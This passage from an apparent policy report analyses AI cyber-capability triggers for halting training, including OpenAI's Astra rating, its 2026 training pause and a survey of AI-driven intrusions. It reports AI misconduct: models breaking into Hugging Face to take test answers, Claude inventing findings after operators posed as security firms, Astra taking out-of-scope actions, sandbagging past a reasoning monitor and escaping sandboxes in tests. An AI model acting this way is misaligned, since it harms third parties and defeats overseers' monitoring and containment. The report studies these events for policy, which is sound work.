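One convincing success is enough to trigger a rule that applies once testers have shown a capability. If the rule instead applies unless testers can rule the capability out, they need convincing evidence of failure, which is much harder to produce. Ten failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 26%. To show that it was below the 1.4% pass mark, testers would need 217 failures in a row. At $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $36,000. A frontier developer could afford that, but the result would apply only to that network, with those tools and that budget.

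On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical capability. It rated the model Critical 25 days later, on 1 September. OpenAI had restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, so a rule that required proof of critical capability would have triggered a halt four days after the restart.

The two rules also give developers different incentives. When a trigger requires proof, a developer that tests lazily gets more time to train. The stricter rule gives it a reason to test well, but also a reason to accept the model's first failure as reassurance. According to tzafaar, OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because, in long attempts on hardened software, it gained partial control but did not produce a complete exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol then took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A more capable model was also involved, so the incident doesn't prove the rating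 wrong, but the test evidently did not cover what the models could do together.

Ruling out a capability also requires a test that the model fails. The US Department of Energy has built a tool, Stormbreaker, that could provide one by making a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Until someone builds a harder network, a rule of this kind would be triggered by default for any model at least as capable as the two that solved Zero Energy.

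## What AI systems have found and attacked since 2024

Flaws found in real software and break-ins at real companies are in one way better evidence than tests, because nobody prepared the targets for a model to attack. But the first account usually comes from the model's developer or a company that sells security services, victims often stay anonymous, and outsiders rarely see the logs. Few people report failures, so the record is a better guide to what AI systems can do at least once than to how often they succeed.

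### The first discoveries

Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, built an AI agent called Big Sleep. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a small database engine inside most phones and web browsers. The researchers had chosen SQLite, selected recent changes to its code and asked the agent to look for related problems. The agent then worked out an input that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release, so it never endangered users.

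Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Another team's system had found a less serious SQLite error earlier that year in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, so Google's claim depends on its error being exploitable. Google's researchers also tried to find the error by fuzzing, but failed after 150 hours of processor time. That is a short run for a fuzzer, and a longer one might have succeeded. Google kept using the agent, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions alongside CodeMender, a tool that repairs flaws automatically.

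XBOW, a system from a security start-up of the same name, worked on a larger scale. In June 2025 it reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a marketplace where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the start-up, XBOW found the flaws by itself, and staff reviewed each report before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. The companies had invited the testing, and no harm followed.

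XBOW had submitted almost 1,060 reports. The targets' owners had fixed 130 of the reported flaws and acknowledged another 303, together about 41% of the total. More than 200 reports were duplicates, and the owners judged that a similar number needed no fix. The ranking also compared individual people with a company that could run many copies of its system, so it measured output more than skill.

### Mythos Preview and the size of the advance

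On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. The model had found nearly all of them, and written many of the exploits, by itself. In a technical post, Anthropic added that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The company's researchers did this work as a test and reported the flaws to the software's makers.

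Anthropic was most worried about what the model could do after finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because Anthropic withheld the details of the more than 99% of flaws that were still unpatched. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the announcement as a sign that autonomous discovery and exploitation were arriving faster. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who didn't doubt some of the results but thought the model "smells overhyped". The sceptic's main complaint was that Anthropic had not made clear how much people had contributed. Quinn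 reported for the news site DIGIT that the model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, but that the institute could not determine whether the model could also attack well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on exploit writing and flaw finding separately. It combined about 15 exploit benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five). Some people had thought the two models equal, which Epoch AI attributed to several testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview and to many of the first benchmarks being too easy to separate the models.

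The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of published flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than searching a whole program for it.

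The most awkward case for Anthropic was curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found issues to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Those tools included several AI scanners, so AI may already have found most of the flaws there were to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Earlier models might therefore have met a trigger based on discovery alone, but the case for a halt in April 2026 would have been much clearer under a trigger based on working exploits.

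### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

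The attackers chose the targets and persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen login details and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen login details and the choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

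Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but people made the most important decisions. Some definitions of autonomy might ignore human approvals, but a rule based on one would still have to count the people who chose the targets and checked the results. They had a lot to check because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

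The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools, which it coordinated with custom software. The model therefore mostly added labour, working at a speed no human team could match. OpenAI's end-to-end condition requires a novel strategy, and the techniques in this campaign were mostly familiar.

The harm is hard to judge because Anthropic named no victims and did not estimate losses. It also published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could use to search their own records for the same group. Several security researchers criticised the company for this and suspected it of exaggeration. The 80% to 90% figure is based on Anthropic's analysis of request rates and activity patterns in its own logs, and nobody outside the company could repeat that analysis.

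### An exploit that criminals may never have used

On 11 May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminal groups planned to use it on a mass scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The exploit bypassed only the second step of a two-step login, so an attacker still needed a valid password.

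Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence was mainly the style of the code, which contained tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that a language model is more likely to spot than a conventional tool is.

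There is no public evidence that anyone was harmed. Google thought its discovery might have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors had probably hindered it. The tool's maker issued a patch. Google did not name the tool, the criminals or the model, so outsiders had little to examine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

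On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, were responsible. During a test of their ability to write exploits, the models had taken the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

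OpenAI's staff had set the test and made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI, the models inferred on their own that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI concluded that advanced models could find and use "novel attack paths" in real systems without seeing the source code.

The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. Neither company has said how much the incident cost. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, advised its users to replace theirs, and reported the incident to law enforcement. California has since sued OpenAI over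 its agents' hacking that summer.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, closed it to researchers and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. Hugging Face's investigators needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack data. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

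This is the best-corroborated case of an AI-run intrusion, because the victim described it before the developer admitted responsibility, and the two had different interests. The disputes have been about disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI, that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI then said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping check its account of what the models did. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

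### Attackers using ordinary models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its strongest models at hacking. Four of the cases are relevant to setting a trigger for halting training.

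**A Russian espionage operation** targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded them. The attackers stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. People directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows. In July, Microsoft had already described the part of the campaign that reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, so that part has a second source.

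**Data theft for extortion.** Anthropic suspects that the criminals behind these thefts were affiliates of a collective called ShinyHunters. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, the criminals stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, which they posted on a public website to pressure the victim to pay. People set the goals and made the demands, but they often did not understand the systems that the AI was searching.

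**An exploit workshop in China.** A group of Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group tested some of its discoveries in its own laboratory. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took student records from one company and citizens' records from a government agency. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation to two undergraduates. In Anthropic's own account, two undergraduates were among several operators, and one operator had interned at a security company, so the case is a weaker example of AI helping novices.

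A lone French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties and media. The hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. In a separate attack on a campaign platform, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found and warned that they were not typical. This time it published technical indicators, so other defenders could look for some of the same attackers. Its claims about how much AI helped each attacker are its own judgement, because nobody knows what the attackers would have managed without AI.

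### Unattended attacks in late 2026

By November, at least one operation was running without human approvals. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named exploit_agent. It monitors patches for widely used software, infers the flaw each one fixes, drafts an exploit and launches it, without human involvement at any stage. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group, but inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both criminal and state-linked hackers were adopting systems built from several cooperating agents.

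Google's claim of a first follows two similar claims. In July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion that it said an AI system ran from end to end, and in 2025 Anthropic claimed the first large attack "largely executed without human intervention". All three claims can be true if Google's covers only people who set out to commit a crime. Exploit_agent works from published patches, so it attacks already known vulnerabilities (N-days), and its noisy methods leave many traces.

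Other attackers were less successful at the same task. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI speeding up discovery, but we cannot tell from the count who or what found the flaws.

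Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the five succeeded. The agency had said in its first notice that every attack succeeded, and it has not explained the change. Three of the attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those got in without causing major disruption. The agency did not name the victims, and nobody knows who was responsible.

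The agency says such agents find weaknesses and attack on their own, often through known flaws that victims have not patched. Italy's incident response team reported that agents had broken into a large number of systems within hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took internet services offline. It found that the attackers still used familiar weaknesses, such as missing passwords and credentials left in public code, but that the attacks had changed in speed, persistence and cost.

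In December the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) also reports that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

### Which conditions AI systems had met by December 2026

AI systems had met two of the proposed triggers. The models that broke into Hugging Face met the Beijing trigger, which concerns what a system is "able to" do. No person directed the intrusion, and the models gained enough control of a large company's servers to have caused serious losses if that had been their goal. This is arguable if actual losses are required, since nobody has published any. The second trigger met was OpenAI's Critical threshold, based on the company's September rating of Astra.

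No public evidence shows an AI system completing an attack on hardened critical infrastructure, the second of the Global Call's examples. The Swiss cases come closest, but nothing suggests that the operators' systems were well defended, and an attacker who gets into an operator's computers still has much more to do before it can cut off customers' power or water.

It is arguable whether the other two Global Call conditions have been met. The Russian operation automated deceptive emails on a large scale, but it did so for experienced spies, and the condition concerns novices. Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than software makers could patch them, but mostly in Anthropic's own tests. The Global Call would ban only uncontrolled release, and Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview. The attack agents that anyone could download in late 2026 were much closer to an uncontrolled release,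 though most of the attacks that agencies described exploited old weaknesses.

In the table, "met" means public evidence supports every part of a condition. "Arguably" means the answer depends on the meaning of a disputed word or on facts only the reporting organisation has seen. "Not met" means evidence for at least one part is missing.

| Event | Beijing: autonomous attacks, serious losses | Global Call: mass social engineering by novices | Global Call: hardened infrastructure | Global Call: zero-days outpace patching | OpenAI: zero-day condition | OpenAI: end-to-end condition | Reason |
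|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Found one flaw from a starting point that people supplied; attacked nothing |
| XBOW, 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Many website flaws, but no sign of exploits across hardened critical systems |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | People approved key steps; known techniques; no published losses |
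| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Arguably | Not met | Not met | Arguably | Arguably | Not met | Exploits for every major system and browser, but outsiders could check few; ability against well-defended networks unknown |
| AI-built zero-day, May 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | One exploit, which needed a valid password; people planned the attack |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Arguably | Nobody directed the intrusion; new attack paths, but "hardened" is open to dispute; too few systems for the zero-day condition |
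| Russian espionage, 2026 | Not met | Arguably | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | AI ran the deceptive emails, but for skilled operators who directed the intrusions |
| Data theft for extortion, 2026 | Arguably | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Serious harm, and agents did nearly all of one theft; people set the goals |
| Chinese exploit workshop, 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Many finds were only possible zero-days, in a narrow range of products; people took part in the intrusions |
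| Lone hacktivist, 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | One new flaw in one product, with a person directing the work |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Arguably | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | No human involvement, but known flaws, no sign of hardened targets and no published losses |
| Swiss attacks, November 2026 | Arguably | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Agents breached two infrastructure operators, but no sign of strong defences, zero-days or major disruption |
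| Perplexity and related attacks, December 2026 | Arguably | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | An autonomous agent and stolen cloud credentials; losses unknown, and no sign of a new technique |

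## OpenAI's Astra model and the training pause of August 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the level at which its policy calls for a halt to development. OpenAI also stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, which is the closest anyone has come to halting training because of a model's cyber capability. But the rating was not the only reason, since OpenAI had already begun to stop work because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other OpenAI models.

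### From the first warning to the release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

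On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger interruption. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to check the new safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour before the large run.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its use for hacking. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

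### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known V8 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The model earns full marks for a flaw if it manages to run its own code in any one of five attempts, so the score does not mean that every attempt worked. Memory may also have helped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and broke in through that instead. The second flaw would be just as useful to a real attacker, but the episode shows that the score partly measures what the model remembers.

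OpenAI's replacement test avoids this problem because its 20 flaws became public after Astra's training data ended. On this test Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, although the task called only for exploits of known flaws.

OpenAI's own security experts ran the most demanding tests. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked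 Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and turn one into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

This is strong evidence on the zero-day condition, though a human intervened slightly by asking the model to try again. The tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI withheld the product names and methods because users might not have installed the patches, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments that mattered most to the rating. In Irregular's separate tests, the model did not succeed against a fully hardened target.

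Another internal test is more relevant to the safety of training than to the rating. OpenAI built 22 challenges from software similar to what it uses to contain its models and control their access to the internet. Astra solved ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, and all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. OpenAI points out that further barriers surround this software. Still, the result gave the company a reason to strengthen its training systems before training anything more capable.

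OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. Its plain-language summary and most of its tests point to the zero-day condition. The best public evidence on the end-to-end condition came from the UK institute's Zero Energy network, three months after the designation.

### Which event stopped the training

In its August post, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, and added that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. In its September account, OpenAI said it had paused "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems.

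The dates support the September account. If the two weeks had ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described them, the pause began no later than 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The system card gives the same order of events. OpenAI introduced strict controls after the incident, and "soon after" decided that Astra might be Critical and tightened them.

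The word "pause" covers several stoppages, which had different causes and lengths.

| What stopped | Reason OpenAI gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | A restricted way to run code returned fairly quickly; OpenAI reviewed the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Hardening the training systems after the incident | Resumed after two weeks, on a smaller scale |
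| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new controls | Possible critical cyber capability | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Higher safety and security standards for the training environment | The largest restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No separate reason | Still on hold on 1 September |

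Only the pause in substandard Astra work clearly follows from the threshold. The hold on the large runs probably resulted from both the threshold and the break-in, since the break-in had exposed weaknesses in the training environment and the Astra finding made it riskier to leave them unfixed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the threshold would have stopped a large run without the break-in.

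News reports tended to give a single cause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), written before OpenAI had disclosed the two-week pause, called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) put the incident in its headline. OpenAI added to the confusion by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That remark was about the safeguards, not the pause, but it is hard to reconcile with the account OpenAI published two weeks later.

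The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. A capability trigger is supposed to halt training before harm occurs, whereas a developer needs no test to know that something has gone wrong after a break-in. If the incident was the main reason for the pause, the pause is better evidence that developers will stop training after an accident than that they will stop when a model reaches a capability threshold.

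### What the policy required and what OpenAI did

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt when a model has reached the Critical level, lasting until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. For models that OpenAI only expects to reach that level, the framework calls for additional safeguards during development but does not mention a halt. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

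The halt clause, read literally, may never have applied, because no model had the Critical rating until 1 September, and by then OpenAI had already written its new requirements and restarted the large run. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless reported that the framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI acted as though a strong suspicion were enough to trigger it. OpenAI therefore acted earlier than the clause strictly requires, but stopped much less than "halt further development" seems to mean.

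Work on Astra that met the new controls continued throughout the pause. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first so that it could resume before other work. The company described the stopped runs as reinforcement learning and reported no halt to pretraining. It called the largest run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether that run was under way when OpenAI stopped it. The difference matters because postponing a run is much easier than interrupting one that already occupies thousands of chips.

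OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The system card confirms that the group and the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for Astra's release, based on an internal report, only a summary of which is public. OpenAI did not name who decided on the 28 August restart or any outside body that had approved it. It said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had written those requirements itself in the preceding weeks and also judged whether it had met them.

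Before the pause, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the company for not yet working out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI then had to develop that response while some of its most important training runs were paused. If it had written the standards a year earlier, the clause would not have required a halt. The clause therefore works as a deadline for preparing safeguards, and a well-prepared developer could train past the Critical level without stopping.

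### The safeguards behind the restart

Before the summer, OpenAI monitored only the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring did not cover the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing, and for Astra it requires monitoring of all tool use.

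Under the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone intervenes. That is slow compared with the attacks of 2026, so the barriers around the model have to contain it until then.

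OpenAI also tried to make Astra less inclined to break out. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier target in the surrounding test system. Attacking that target counted as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in about 55% of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the separate filters that OpenAI applies to its released models.

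Outside testers found further cause for concern. In the system card, the UK institute reports simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, including inventing fake identities and trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in two of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, which may explain some of this behaviour, and the institute was still investigating. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw little misbehaviour. But Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 41% of Apollo's samples, or 51% at the highest reasoning setting, so Apollo did not consider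 the low rates of misbehaviour strong evidence either way.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, says that Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly underperformed.

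That finding casts more doubt on the next use of the trigger than on this one. Astra's rating is based on its successes, which a model cannot fake by holding back, but a successor's failures on the same tests would be harder to trust.

### What the pause and the safeguards cost

OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much money they cost. The only firm figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A training run uses computing power both to produce the output that is monitored and to adjust the model's weights, so monitoring should increase the run's total by a smaller percentage. The extra computing power is needed for as long as the monitoring continues, whereas the pause lasted only weeks.

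OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% for customers in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some defensive work by agencies and businesses.

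OpenAI later said that the pause had also put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is plausible because its rivals did not stop. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The article added that both companies were slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

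However, the damage to OpenAI's progress was not obvious to outsiders. By 1 December the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much faster on the UK institute's Zero Energy network. The pause may have delayed that model, but only OpenAI knows by how much.

### How others read it

OpenAI presented the two weeks as proof that it was "pacing model development", a phrase the leading developers had adopted together. There is a fair case for that view, since the company acted on a suspicion, told the public the next day and accepted a delay that no law required. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

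The less generous view is that OpenAI had little choice, because its models had just broken into another firm. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu, Meta had disclosed days earlier that a model it was developing had also hacked an outside system. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time, so OpenAI had an interest in showing that it could restrain itself.

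### From a cyber threshold to a general safety case

OpenAI rated and released Astra under the April 2025 cyber thresholds, although it had already begun rewriting the framework. OpenAI's later documents focus more on whether the company can justify a training run.

In September, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as used in aviation and the nuclear industry. OpenAI called such rigour an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the approach across a model's life, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use,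 and protection against misuse after release.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, illustrates why written safeguards alone should not be enough to end a halt. The company had moved frontier training and testing into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the barriers. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the physical machine), reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks.

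By December OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes a post by OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They wanted limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and a series of thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and Astra had become harder to monitor. The proposal did not settle where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

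### One company's pause and an international halt

The Astra case makes it hard for companies to argue that selective pauses are technically impossible. OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models before its tests were conclusive, continued its safety research, and resumed the training within weeks, apparently without lasting damage to its business. An international agreement could reasonably require companies to do the same.

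The pause is much weaker evidence that governments could impose a halt on an unwilling developer. OpenAI chose what to stop, measured its own model, wrote the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them. The public knows about the stopped runs only from OpenAI's statements. A rival government would have had no way to confirm that a given run had stopped, or to object when it restarted.

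A developer could lose less ground to competitors under an international halt, since everyone would stop at once. OpenAI makes this argument for shared rules, and it holds as long as each company believes that the others are complying. The pause in the summer of 2026 did not test that belief, because OpenAI stopped alone and for a short time. A pause of a few weeks also does not show how a company, its investors or its government would behave in the sixth month of a longer one.

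The pause also had a different purpose from the international halt that campaigners have in mind. OpenAI wanted to make its own laboratory safe enough to continue training, and its engineers could do most of that work themselves. An international halt would also have to give the rest of the world time to repair its software, and the Log4j repairs alone may take a decade. On 28 August OpenAI's training environment was ready for the large run, but the hospitals, power companies and small firms that a more capable model might one day attack were hardly better defended than three weeks earlier.

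## What a training halt achieves that a release limit does not

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026 to make its laboratory safe, which restrictions on customers could not have done. A model with dangerous cyber ability can lead to harm in at least four ways. Outsiders can misuse it, thieves can take it, it can act without permission while its developer is training or testing it, and its abilities can spread to later models. Release limits and training halts affect these paths differently, and the effect of a halt also depends on its timing.

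| Path to harm | Release limit | Halt after the model exists | Halt before it reaches the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Blocks most of it | No effect on that model | Prevents it |
| Theft of the weights | No effect | No effect on that model, but no better one to steal | Prevents it |
| Unauthorised action in the laboratory | No effect | Ends the risk from training, but not from tests or internal use | Prevents it at that level |
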